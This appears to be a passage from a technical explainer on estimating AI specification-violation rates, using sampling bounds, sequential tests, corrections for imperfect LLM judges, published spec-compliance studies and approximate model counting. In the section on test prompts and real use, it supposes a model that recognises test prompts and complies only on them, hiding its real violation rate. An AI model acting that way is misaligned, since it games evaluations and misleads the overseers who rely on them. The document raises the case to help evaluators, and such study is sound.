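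One can fit a small chain to the agent's logs and solve the resulting equations, but the answer describes the fitted chain and may not hold for the agent. For example, an agent that strictly alternates between sending and waiting never breaks the rule "never send twice in a row". A single-state chain fitted to the same logs sends with probability one half at each step, so it almost certainly breaks the rule within a few dozen steps. A second state would fix this example, but nobody knows in advance how many states a language model would need.

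The automaton is useful even if the equations are impractical to solve. A program can run it alongside the agent and block every send until approval arrives, which enforces the rule however the agent chooses its actions. This does not measure how often the agent would have broken the rule, and it changes the agent's other behaviour. If the program blocks sends and scales up the remaining probabilities, the document agent obtains approval with probability 5/9 at each step. In unblocked runs that keep the rule, the probability is 0.6, as the split chain showed.

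The automaton can also check sampled runs, and sequential tests can reduce the number of runs needed. Every run has to stop at some point, so some will end before it is clear whether they would break the rule. After three steps, the document agent has broken the rule in 15.6% of runs, and the outcome is still pending in another 6.4%. Its long-run violation rate is therefore between 15.6% and 22%, and longer runs would narrow this range.

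## Random sampling and its error

To estimate how often a model complies, one can draw behaviours at random from the stated distribution, test each one and calculate the share that passes. The number of behaviours needed depends on the accuracy required, not on how many possible inputs or parameters the model has.

### How many samples are enough

Let X_i be 1 if the i-th of n independent behaviours passes and 0 if it fails, and let p̂ be their average. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true fraction p. The proof starts from the fact that if p̂ is at least p + ε, then exp(λ Σ(X_i − p)) is at least exp(λnε) for any positive λ. A quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, so

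Pr[p̂ − p ≥ ε] ≤ E[exp(λ Σ(X_i − p))] / exp(λnε).

Because the samples are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n equal factors. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8), which follows from the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4. The right-hand side is therefore at most exp(n(λ²/8 − λε)). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for underestimates, so

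Pr[|p̂ − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the required number of samples is ln 40 / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445. This number is the same for the bank's coin-tossing assistant and a model with a trillion parameters, though each sample from the large model takes more compute to generate.

The number of samples needed grows much faster with accuracy than with confidence. Halving ε from 0.01 to 0.005 quadruples the number of samples to 73,778. With ε at 0.01, reducing the chance of a larger error from 5% to one in a million also takes only about four times as many samples, 72,544. The same samples can be used for many rules. To have 95% confidence that the estimates for 20 rules are all within 0.01 of the true fractions, we divide δ by 20 and need 33,424 samples.

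Hoeffding's formula gives a conservative sample size because it has to hold for every value of p. The normal approximation gives about 9,600 samples when p is one half, which is why 10,000 texts were enough for Pachet and Roy's model. When p is 1% or 99%, it gives about 380.

### Intervals for small samples

After sampling, an exact binomial interval usually gives tighter bounds on the violation rate than Hoeffding's inequality. The 95% interval contains every violation rate at which the probability of seeing at least as many violations as observed and the probability of seeing at most as many are both above 2.5%.

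If none of n sampled behaviours violates the specification, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate is v, the probability of seeing no violations in n samples is (1 − v)^n, which falls to 5% when v is about 3/n because ln 0.05 is close to −3. For example, 3,000 samples without a violation give a bound of about 0.1%. A single violation among the n samples raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples without a violation, so very rare violations need other methods.

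The textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), assumes that p̂ is roughly normally distributed. When the sample contains no violations, the interval has zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard deviation from each candidate rate instead of the observed one.

| Violations in 100 samples | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
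| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations of models with known accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for small evaluations with yes-or-no outcomes.

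For a safety claim, the more conservative exact interval may be worth its extra width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in almost all cases, the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage can drop to 89%, which happens with 11 samples and a true rate of 95%.

### Stopping early

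A fixed sample size wastes effort if the model is clearly good or clearly bad. With Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for industrial quality control, the tester checks the evidence after every sample and stops once it is strong enough for a verdict. The tester first chooses two violation rates, for example 1% as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable. If the true rate lies between them, either verdict counts as correct.

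The test tracks how many times more likely the results so far would be if the violation rate were 2% than if it were 1%. This ratio starts at 1, doubles with each violation, and is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 with each acceptable behaviour. The tester rejects the model when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps the chance of either kind of error to about 5%. A model passes if its first 291 behaviours are all acceptable, and fails if five of its first 50 are violations.

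By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 850 samples on average if the true rate is 1%, and 680 if it is 2%. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 1,550. A developer cannot safely stop early in this way with ordinary 95% intervals, because recalculating the interval after every batch and stopping at the first favourable result adds another chance of error with each look.

Statistical model checking applies these tests to simulated runs of a program or agent. For the document agent, the automaton would check whether each run keeps the rule, and the test would decide whether enough runs do. Unlike the equations for the Markov chain, this method works for an agent whose behaviour depends on its whole history, because the tester only has to run the agent.

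### Why majority questions remain hard

The sequential test relies on a gap between the two rates, and it needs about a hundred times as many samples when the gap is ten times narrower. Majority-SAT does not assume a gap, so for a formula with k variables, the satisfying fractions to be told apart can be as close as 1/2 and 1/2 − 2^−k.

When close to half of all assignments satisfy a formula, the share of n random assignments that satisfy it typically differs from the true fraction by about 1/(2√n). Making this error as small as the gap takes on the order of 4^k samples, which is about 10^60 for 100 variables. Trying every assignment takes only 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, so sampling is slower than exhaustive search here. A better analysis of the samples cannot help much, because the information each sample gives about which fraction is the true one is proportional to the square of the gap.

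The PP-hardness proofs depend on these close cases. In the construction that recovers an exact count from threshold questions, two neighbouring questions about a formula with 100 variables lead to fractions that differ by only one part in 2^101. An estimate accurate to 0.01 is too coarse to answer either question, so fast sampling does not contradict PP-hardness.

The same margin separates BPP from PP. Because a BPP algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time, taking the majority answer from about 250 runs reduces the chance of error below one in a million for any input size. PP has no minimum margin, so the number of runs needed can grow exponentially with the input size.

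### Estimating the fraction without randomness

Suppose we want to estimate the fraction of inputs that a Boolean circuit accepts to within 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 random inputs are enough for 95% confidence. No known deterministic algorithm achieves this accuracy for every circuit in polynomial time. A fixed list of test inputs would not work, because some circuits accept everything on the list and reject nearly everything else.

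Theorists hope to replace the random inputs with the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no small circuit can distinguish from truly random bits. If the seed's length is proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size, there are polynomially many seeds, so a deterministic algorithm can try them all and average the results.

Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that such pseudorandom generators exist if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size. Most theorists believe this assumption, which implies that P = BPP, meaning that any yes-or-no problem a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time without randomness. Primality testing is consistent with this belief, since fast randomised tests were known for decades before a deterministic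 polynomial-time algorithm was found in 2002.

A proof seems far off. Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson showed in 2002 that a polynomial-time deterministic algorithm for the circuit problem would imply a lower bound on circuit size that no one has yet managed to prove. Deterministic estimates exist for restricted cases, such as formulas with clauses of limited length. For these, running Akmal and Williams's algorithm at thresholds of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on locates the fraction to within one percentage point, although the constant factors make this impractical.

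These open questions have little effect on testing in practice, where software already draws its samples with pseudorandom generators. Nobody has proved that these generators work for every model, but it would be a strange coincidence if a model's failures were correlated with a generator's output.

### Several responses to one prompt

Hoeffding's formula assumes independent samples. Evaluators often generate several responses to each prompt, and these tend to pass or fail together because some prompts are harder than others. If each prompt has m responses and there are n responses in total, the variance of the estimate is

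Var(p̂) = (p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two responses to the same prompt. The second factor, called the design effect, arises because each response is correlated with m − 1 others. If ρ is 1, all the responses to a prompt together are worth only one.

The bank's coin-tossing assistant gives an acceptable response three times in four to the half of customers who have passed the identity check and one time in four to the rest, so ρ is 1/4. If a tester draws 1,000 customers and generates ten responses for each, the design effect is 3.25, so the 10,000 responses give an estimate about as precise as 3,080 independent responses would.

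*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of an estimate into a part from the choice of prompts and a part from randomness in the responses. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which uses eight responses to each of 200 prompts, makes the same distinction. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the part from randomness in the responses. If the chance of success varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across prompts, a second response to each prompt reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a fixed total number of responses, using a new prompt for each one gives the lowest variance.

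Lowering the model's sampling temperature makes its choice of tokens less random, but Miller advises against using this to reduce the noise because it changes the behaviour being measured. In his example, a model's chance of giving the right answer is uniformly distributed across questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives the more likely answer, which triples the part of the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

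Different prompts can also be related, for example if they come from the same template or ask about the same passage. Miller handles such groups by adding a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄).

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different results i and j from the same group. The corrected standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 10% larger than the ordinary one on RACE-H, another reading test.

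GSM-Symbolic is a benchmark that turns each of its school-maths templates into many similar problems. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used it to measure how sampling similar problems affects the error in a model's score. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template. When ten problems came from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time.

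An evaluation with few groups contains too little information to correct the interval. Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's correction gives intervals that are too narrow on small samples. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier evaluations, which brought coverage for single attempts back to between 93% and 98%. The correction also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, whose programming tasks come from 12 code repositories, ρ was only about 0.04. There, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

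Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial formula predicts, especially for agents.

### Test prompts and real use

The sampling guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples come from. If a tester assumes that half of the bank's customers have passed the identity check but the real share is 90%, the estimate will approach 50% instead of 70%, and more samples will only narrow the interval around 50%.

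If the tester knows the real mix of customers, weighting the two groups gives the right answer: 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. This works only for differences that the tester has recorded. If the tester doesn't know the real mix, the error is still limited. If the two distributions disagree by at most d on the probability of any event, and the model behaves the same way on the same input, the satisfying fractions also differ by at most d. For the two mixes of customers, d is 0.4 and the actual difference is 0.2.

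A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Suppose it breaks the specification in 1% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 90% of test prompts and always complies on those. Its violation rate in the test is then 0.1%. A sample of 18,445 prompts would contain about 18 violations, and the exact interval would be roughly 0.06% to 0.15%, far below the 1% rate in ordinary conversations. The formula's guarantee still holds, but only for the violation rate on test prompts.

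Sampling real conversations avoids both problems, but it measures violations only after they happen. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* recommends that developers publish such results after deployment, if possible in a way that protects users' privacy. It also recommends that the report accompanying each new model include an evaluation for every behaviour in the specification, or explain why there is none.

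### Judges that make mistakes

People cannot cheaply read 18,445 replies, so most studies use a language model as the judge. Let p now stand for the violation rate, s for the share of violations that the judge detects, and f for the share of acceptable behaviours that it wrongly flags. The share of all behaviours that it flags is

q = p·s + (1 − p)·f.

Suppose the true violation rate p is 0.1%, and the judge flags a share s = 90% of violations and a share f = 1% of acceptable behaviours. Of 10,000 behaviours, 10 are violations, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable ones. It therefore flags 1.09% of all behaviours, about eleven times the true violation rate, and only about 8% of the flagged behaviours are violations. The same judge gives a much closer estimate for a model with a violation rate of 20%, where it flags 18.8% of behaviours.

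Solving the equation for p gives a correction:

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. To estimate s and f, people have to label a separate set of behaviours.

This takes a very large number of labels when violations are rare. If the judge flags 1.09% of behaviours and we estimate f as 1.1% when it is actually 1%, the corrected violation rate is slightly negative. Estimating f to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 150,000 correctly labelled acceptable behaviours. Estimating s requires known violations, which are hard to find if the model rarely commits them. Testers can write violations themselves, but these may be easier for a judge to detect than natural ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge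 Estimation* (2026) also warns that corrected estimates can be unstable if few behaviours have labels, and that the correction cannot fully make up for a poor judge.

Having people check only the flagged behaviours is often less work. In the example, they would read 109 behaviours instead of 10,000 and confirm about 9 violations. Dividing 9 by s gives an estimate of 10. The false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate, but s still does, and the number of violations in the sample still varies by chance.

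Ranking two models by how often they violate the specification is easier than estimating either model's violation rate. If s and f are the same for both models and s is larger than f, the model with more violations also gets more flags on average. The ranking can be wrong if the judge is stricter about one model's style than the other's.

### Measured compliance with published specifications

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are long published documents that describe how the companies' models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against these documents and a set of rules from Google. OpenAI's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested the company's own models against the Model Spec. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) tested models from several developers against the OpenAI and Anthropic documents and against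 financial and AI regulations.

| Study | Test prompts | Judge | Results on the developer's own document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2,360, with 20 per statement | A model from the same developer | Compliant responses: Anthropic 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9%, Google 64% |
| Guo and Wolfe | 596, covering 225 clauses | GPT-5 Thinking | Compliant responses: GPT-4o 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 87% |
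| Rhodes and Singer | Four for each of 397 rules | Claude Opus 4.5 | Violations of strict rules: GPT-4o 36.2%, Claude Sonnet 3.4%, Claude Haiku 0% |

None of these figures estimates how often the models comply in ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 search for prompts that would test each statement, then selected prompts whose judge scores were spread evenly from low to high, so the results depend partly on that selection. Google's rules come from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot, so the 64% measures how well Gemini follows rules written for another system. Guo and Wolfe used simple everyday situations, and warn that their absolute scores "should not be taken too seriously" because the prompts are not weighted by real-world use. A quarter of Rhodes and Singer's prompts put the model under adversarial pressure.

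Ahmed et al. and Rhodes and Singer also ran the models without random sampling, always taking the most probable token. Users normally see responses sampled at a higher temperature, which may have a different violation rate.

Guo and Wolfe's sample of 596 prompts allows only coarse comparisons between models. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points, even before correcting for prompts that test the same clause. The 17-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is far too large to be chance, but the two-point difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be. Comparing the two newer models prompt by prompt would reduce the margin of error on their difference, but it would still be about 2.6 points if their results had a correlation of 0.5.

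Claude Haiku had no violations in 88 prompts. If all 88 results are independent, its violation rate on such prompts is below 3.4% with 95% confidence, by the exact calculation behind the rule of three. But the prompts cover only 22 rules, with four prompts for each. If the four results for each rule always agreed, there would be 22 independent results, and the bound would rise to 12.7%.

In their abstract, Rhodes and Singer report instead that GPT-4o fails 70.7% of the strict rules in the Model Spec. They count a rule as failed if the model breaks it on at least one of the four prompts, so the figure would rise with more prompts per rule even if the model stayed the same. If violations were independent, a rate of 36.2% per prompt would lead to at least one failure on 83% of the rules. The reported 70.7% is lower, which shows that the violations are concentrated in certain rules. *SpecEval*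 had measured leading models against their own developers' specifications more than a year earlier, though Rhodes and Singer believed that theirs was the first such measurement.

Each study's results depend heavily on its judge. Guo and Wolfe used GPT-5 Thinking, which was also the highest-scoring model. They gave it a short rubric for each prompt, checked the rubrics against human labels and took the median of five scores per response. The median reduces random variation in the judge's scores, but it would not remove a consistent preference for its own style. In *SpecEval*, the judges marked responses as violations for giving CPR instructions in an emergency, because the Model Spec asked for generic advice in dangerous situations. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the specification's wording and the judges' literal reading of it.

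Rhodes and Singer measured the judge's influence by having models from Google and OpenAI rescore some of the responses. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, but the compliance score of one model, Gemma 2 9B, varied by 21.6 percentage points depending on the judge. Increasing the sample to 18,445 independent behaviours would reduce the random error to one percentage point but would not reduce this difference.

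## Estimates within a constant factor

Random sampling estimates a violation rate of 20% well but does badly when the rate is one in a million. For rare violations, a tester would prefer an estimate within a fixed factor of the true rate, however small that rate is. No fast algorithm can guarantee such an estimate for every model unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

### Zero violations or one

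An algorithm that always estimated the number of violations to within a factor of 1,000 would have to output 0 for a model with no violations and a positive number for any other model. Its output would therefore show whether any violation exists, which is an NP-complete question. The same argument works for every finite factor.

The problem remains hard even if every model is guaranteed to have at least one violation. Given a formula A, one can build a model whose input is an assignment to A's variables plus 20 extra bits. The model violates its specification whenever the assignment satisfies A, whatever the extra bits are, and also on one fixed input. It therefore has exactly one violation if A is unsatisfiable and at least 2^20, or 1,048,576, if A is satisfiable. An estimate within a factor of 1,000 would be at most 1,000 if A is unsatisfiable and at least 1,048 if A is satisfiable, so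 an algorithm that produced such estimates would also solve SAT.

A relative error means little unless one states which fraction it refers to. If a model violates its specification once in a million behaviours, its satisfying fraction is 0.999999. An estimate of 0.99 has a relative error of about 1%, but it implies a violation rate of 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. When the satisfying fraction is at least one half, an additive error of ε is a relative error of at most 2ε, so a few thousand samples are enough to keep the relative error small. Estimating the violation rate in this example to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 million samples.

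### What an NP oracle adds

In 1983 Larry Stockmeyer proved that a fast randomised algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate any count in #P to within any fixed factor. His method uses random hash functions. Later versions build these from parity constraints, the random even-or-odd constraints in Toda's proof. Any given assignment satisfies such a constraint with probability 1/2.

Suppose 3,000 inputs violate a specification. Eight random constraints leave about 12 violations on average, and at least one remains more than 90% of the time. Fifteen constraints leave 0.09 on average, so usually none remain. The algorithm uses the oracle to check whether any violation remains, and repeats this with fresh constraints. It looks for the number of constraints at which the answer changes from mostly yes to mostly no. As *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) explains,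 a few repetitions are enough to estimate the count to within a constant factor.

Copying the formula makes a rough estimate more precise. Ten copies of F joined together, each with its own variables, have 4^10, or 1,048,576, satisfying assignments. The tenth root of any estimate within a factor of 2 of this number is between 3.7 and 4.3, so F must have four satisfying assignments.

Approximate counting is probably much easier than exact counting. By Toda's theorem, an oracle for exact counts would be enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time, but estimates within 1% need only randomness and an oracle for NP. Removing the randomness seems to require a stronger oracle. *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that deterministic methods using an oracle for questions with two layers of quantifiers have not led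 to practical software.

### Hashing with a SAT solver

Nobody implemented Stockmeyer's method until the 2000s, because no software could answer NP questions well enough. SAT solvers then improved greatly. *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2013) presented ApproxMC, a program that uses a SAT solver in place of the oracle. ApproxMC adds constraints only until few enough solutions remain to list them all, so it doesn't need copies of the formula.

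Suppose an input has 20 bits, and 3,000 of the 2^20 possible inputs are violations. With a tolerance of ε = 0.8, the estimate must lie between 3,000/1.8 ≈ 1,667 and 3,000 × 1.8 = 5,400. At this tolerance, ApproxMC lists at most 72 violations. The solver finds one, the program excludes it, and the solver looks for another. If the list reaches 72, the program adds more constraints. Five constraints leave about 94 violations on average, and six leave about 47. If the program finds exactly 50 after six constraints, it multiplies by 2^6 and returns 3,200.

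Any two assignments meet a random constraint independently of each other, so the variance of the number left is at most its mean, and the number is rarely far from that mean. With six constraints, the standard deviation is just under 7, so a typical round leaves between 40 and 54 violations and gives an estimate between 2,560 and 3,456.

Some rounds still go wrong, so ApproxMC repeats the procedure with new constraints and returns the median. The median is outside the permitted range only if at least half of the rounds are too high or at least half are too low. With enough rounds, the true count N and the estimate c satisfy

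Pr[N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N] ≥ 1 − δ.

An estimate with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.001 used to take 117 rounds. *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2023) cut this to 19 by rounding up very small final counts, which are more likely to be too low than correct. If only 20 violations were left after six constraints, the estimate would be 1,280, which is below the permitted range. The method raises any count below about 35 to that number, which gives an acceptable estimate of about 2,250. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) then treated the choice of settings as an optimisation problem. For the same ε and δ, its version needs 13 rounds and lists at most 52 solutions in each.

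The number of solver calls grows in proportion to

(1/ε²) × log n × log(1/δ)

for a formula with n variables. The factor log n comes from the search for the right number of constraints. An added constraint can only remove solutions, so the program can skip ahead and then narrow down the range instead of trying every number in turn. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi introduced this improvement in 2016 with ApproxMC's second version, which *Constrained Counting and Sampling* (2018) also describes. Accuracy is more expensive: for a tolerance of 10%, ApproxMC's standard formula raises the limit on the list from 72 to about 1,300.

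ApproxMC's main advantage over random sampling is that the number of constraints it needs depends only on the number of violations. If 3,000 inputs out of 2^100 were violations, random sampling would almost certainly never find one, but six constraints would leave about 47 of them. However, each solver call is an NP-complete problem and can take exponential time. The constraints make these problems harder because each one involves about half of the variables, and writing a parity constraint on k variables directly as clauses takes 2^(k−1) clauses. ApproxMC therefore uses a solver that handles parity constraints natively.

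Lei and colleagues' version solved 1,964 of 2,690 test formulas within 5,000 seconds each. Its mean observed error was 2.7%, with a permitted error of 80%. Newer programs also handle variables that aren't Boolean. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) presents a program for formulas that can also contain continuous quantities. It counted 456 test instances, while the best earlier tool counted 83. *CSB* (2026) handles formulas about binary numbers of fixed length, which are common in software verification. It counted 640 of 661 instances approximately and 418 exactly, while an earlier approximate counter counted 111.

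The guarantee also depends on the program being free of errors. Tan and colleagues proved ApproxMC's guarantee in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They found minor flaws in the published analysis, as well as a slight bias in the random bits, an infinite loop on certain random seeds and a bug in the SAT solver. Their version also produces a certificate for each run. In each round, a checker only has to confirm that the listed solutions are valid and that no others exist. The checker fully certified 84.7% of the runs that produced certificates, though this certification assumes that the random bits were random.

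### Counting and sampling

Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximately counting solutions and sampling them almost uniformly are equally hard for a broad class of problems, including SAT.

A program that can count satisfying assignments can also sample them uniformly, by choosing one variable at a time. F has two satisfying assignments with x1 = 0 and two with x1 = 1, so the program chooses x1 by a fair coin toss. If it chooses 0, both remaining assignments have x2 = 1, so it sets x2 to 1 and tosses another coin for x3. With approximate counts, the samples are close to uniform if the counts are accurate enough.

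A program that can sample a formula's solutions can also count them. About half of F's sampled solutions have x1 = 1. Among those, about half have x2 = 1, and all solutions with x1 = x2 = 1 have x3 = 1. The assignment (1, 1, 1) therefore makes up 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/4 of all solutions, so F must have four solutions. The program chooses the more common value at each step so that it never has to estimate a small share.

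An NP oracle is therefore also enough for almost uniform sampling, as *A New Probabilistic Algorithm for Approximate Model Counting* (2017) notes. With a good enough SAT solver, a tester could draw typical violations to inspect, even if random testing would never find any.

### Neural networks

Rewriting a network as a formula with short clauses made the threshold question harder, because the extra variables for the gates shrink the satisfying fraction. Hashing avoids this problem because the rewriting preserves the number of violating inputs, and a relative error in a count doesn't depend on the total number of assignments. The parity constraints only need to include the input bits, since these determine all the other variables.

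Researchers first applied approximate counting to binarised networks, whose units take only two values and are therefore easy to express as formulas. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, in *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, credit the 2019 paper *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* with reducing the problem of measuring these networks' robustness to approximate counting. Marzari and colleagues point out that the results don't carry over to ordinary networks, because binarising a network generally changes which inputs violate the specification. Large language models are also too big for this method, because a model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly that many multiplications for each token, and each multiplication would need its own set of gates in the formula.

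Marzari and colleagues proved that counting violating inputs is #P-complete, then developed CountingProVe, an approximate method for ordinary networks. It draws random inputs, cuts the input space along one dimension at the median of those that violate the requirement, and keeps one of the two sides at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough for an exact counter, which splits the region until every piece either complies throughout or violates throughout. After s cuts, CountingProVe estimates the total number of violations by multiplying the number in the remaining region by 2^s.

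Each violation survives each cut with probability 1/2, wherever the cut is. The result is therefore correct on average even if the cuts divide the violations unevenly. For example, if a cut divides eight violations into six and two, doubling the number on the chosen side gives 12 or 4, which average 8. CountingProVe divides its result by 2^β, where β is a small positive number. A nonnegative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c, so the reduced result exceeds the true count with probability at most 2^−β. The program runs t times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if every run's result is too high. This happens with probability at most 2^(−βt).

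With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the lower bound holds with probability above 99%. Applying the same procedure to the compliant inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues state 99% confidence for the whole interval, but either bound can fail, so the argument supports only about 98.4%.

They tested CountingProVe on small random networks and on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system.

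| Network | Exact violation rate | CountingProVe interval | CountingProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, two inputs | 20.78%, after 234 minutes | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 minutes |
| Random, ten inputs | No result after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7, requirement 2 | No result after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 4.9, requirement 2 | No result after 24 hours | 0.10% to 2.61% | 247 minutes |
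| ACAS Xu 1.2, requirement 3 | 0%, known from earlier verification | 0% to 2.88% | 216 minutes |

CountingProVe is much faster than exact counting, but it doesn't give an estimate within a constant factor. For ACAS Xu 4.9, its upper bound is 26 times its lower bound. For ACAS Xu 3.3, a yes-or-no verifier proved in 74 seconds that no input violates requirement 2, while CountingProVe took four hours to show that the violation rate is at most 2.54%.

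Plain random sampling would have done as well on these networks. The ACAS Xu intervals for requirement 2 average 2.83 percentage points wide. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 13,200 random inputs give an interval of that width with 99% confidence, whereas CountingProVe used three million samples to choose a single cut.

### The chance of breaking at least one rule

In one important case, a fast algorithm can guarantee a small relative error without any solver. Richard Karp and Michael Luby showed in 1983 how to estimate the probability that at least one of several events happens, however small it is. Here the events are violations of separate rules. Their method has three requirements:

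- the violation probability v_i of each rule is known;
- one can draw random behaviours that break a given rule;
- one can quickly check which rules a behaviour breaks.

Let V be the sum of all the v_i. The method picks rule i with probability v_i/V, draws a random behaviour that breaks that rule, and records 1/c, where c is the total number of rules the behaviour breaks. It repeats these steps, and the estimate is V times the average recorded value.

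Dividing by c corrects for overlaps. The method can draw a behaviour that breaks three rules through any of the three, so it draws that behaviour three times as often as it should, but counts each draw as only a third.

In F, each of the two rules fails in a quarter of all assignments, so V = 1/2. The violations of "x1 or x2" are 000 and 001, and those of "not x1 or x3" are 100 and 110. None of them breaks both rules, so every draw records 1 and the estimate is exactly 1/2 after any number of draws. Adding the rule "x2 or x3", which 000 and 100 break, raises V to 3/4. There are now six equally likely draws:

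| Rule picked | Violation drawn | Rules broken | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | 000 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x1 or x2 | 001 | 1 | 1 |
| not x1 or x3 | 100 | 2 | 1/2 |
| not x1 or x3 | 110 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 or x3 | 000 | 2 | 1/2 |
| x2 or x3 | 100 | 2 | 1/2 |

The average record is 2/3, and 2/3 × 3/4 is again 1/2.

With m rules, every record is at least 1/m, so the average is also at least 1/m, even if violations are extremely rare. Estimating the chance of a violation to within a relative error ε, with confidence 1 − δ, therefore takes at most 3m ln(2/δ)/ε² draws. For 20 rules, a 10% error and 95% confidence, this is about 22,000 draws, whether the violation rate is one in ten or one in a trillion.

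The method works for any CNF specification if all assignments are equally likely. A clause with k distinct variables fails with probability 2^−k, and setting its literals to false and the other variables at random gives a random violation of it. The violation rate is therefore easy to estimate in relative terms, but the satisfying fraction is not, because a relative estimate of it would reveal whether the formula is satisfiable. *On Hashing-Based Approaches to Approximate DNF-Counting* (2017) discusses hashing, which also works here. It needs no SAT solver in this case, because once a clause's literals are all false, the parity constraints on the remaining variables are linear equations.

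Karp and Luby's method also helps with the agent that must not send any of 20 documents before approval, provided the agent is a small Markov chain. Each document needs only a three-state deterministic automaton, so the method avoids the huge one for all the documents together. Solving the equations for each document separately gives the v_i. Splitting the chain as Courcoubetis and Yannakakis do gives random runs that break the chosen rule, and counting the documents the agent sent too early in each run is then easy.

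Someone testing a language model usually knows neither the violation probabilities v_i nor how to sample violations of a particular rule. Estimating the v_i by ordinary sampling requires enough samples to find violations of each rule, which is the difficulty the method was supposed to avoid.

### Strings that an automaton accepts

Counting the strings that a nondeterministic automaton accepts involves the same overlap problem, with branches in place of rules. But we do not know in advance how many strings each branch accepts or how to draw them at random.

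Approximate counting algorithms for automata work backwards from the end of the string. For each state and each number of remaining symbols, they keep an estimate of how many strings lead to acceptance and a random sample of those strings. To handle a state with one more symbol remaining, they take the samples from all possible next states and put the new symbol in front. If a string appears through several next states, they keep only the copy from the first one in a fixed order, which they can do because checking whether a state accepts a given string is quick.

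The automaton for F's violations with the extra clause "x2 or x3" has six accepting runs but accepts only four strings. If its branches follow the order of the clauses above, the program counts 000 and 001 under "x1 or x2", and 100 and 110 under "not x1 or x3". The third branch adds no new strings, so the program gets the correct total of four.

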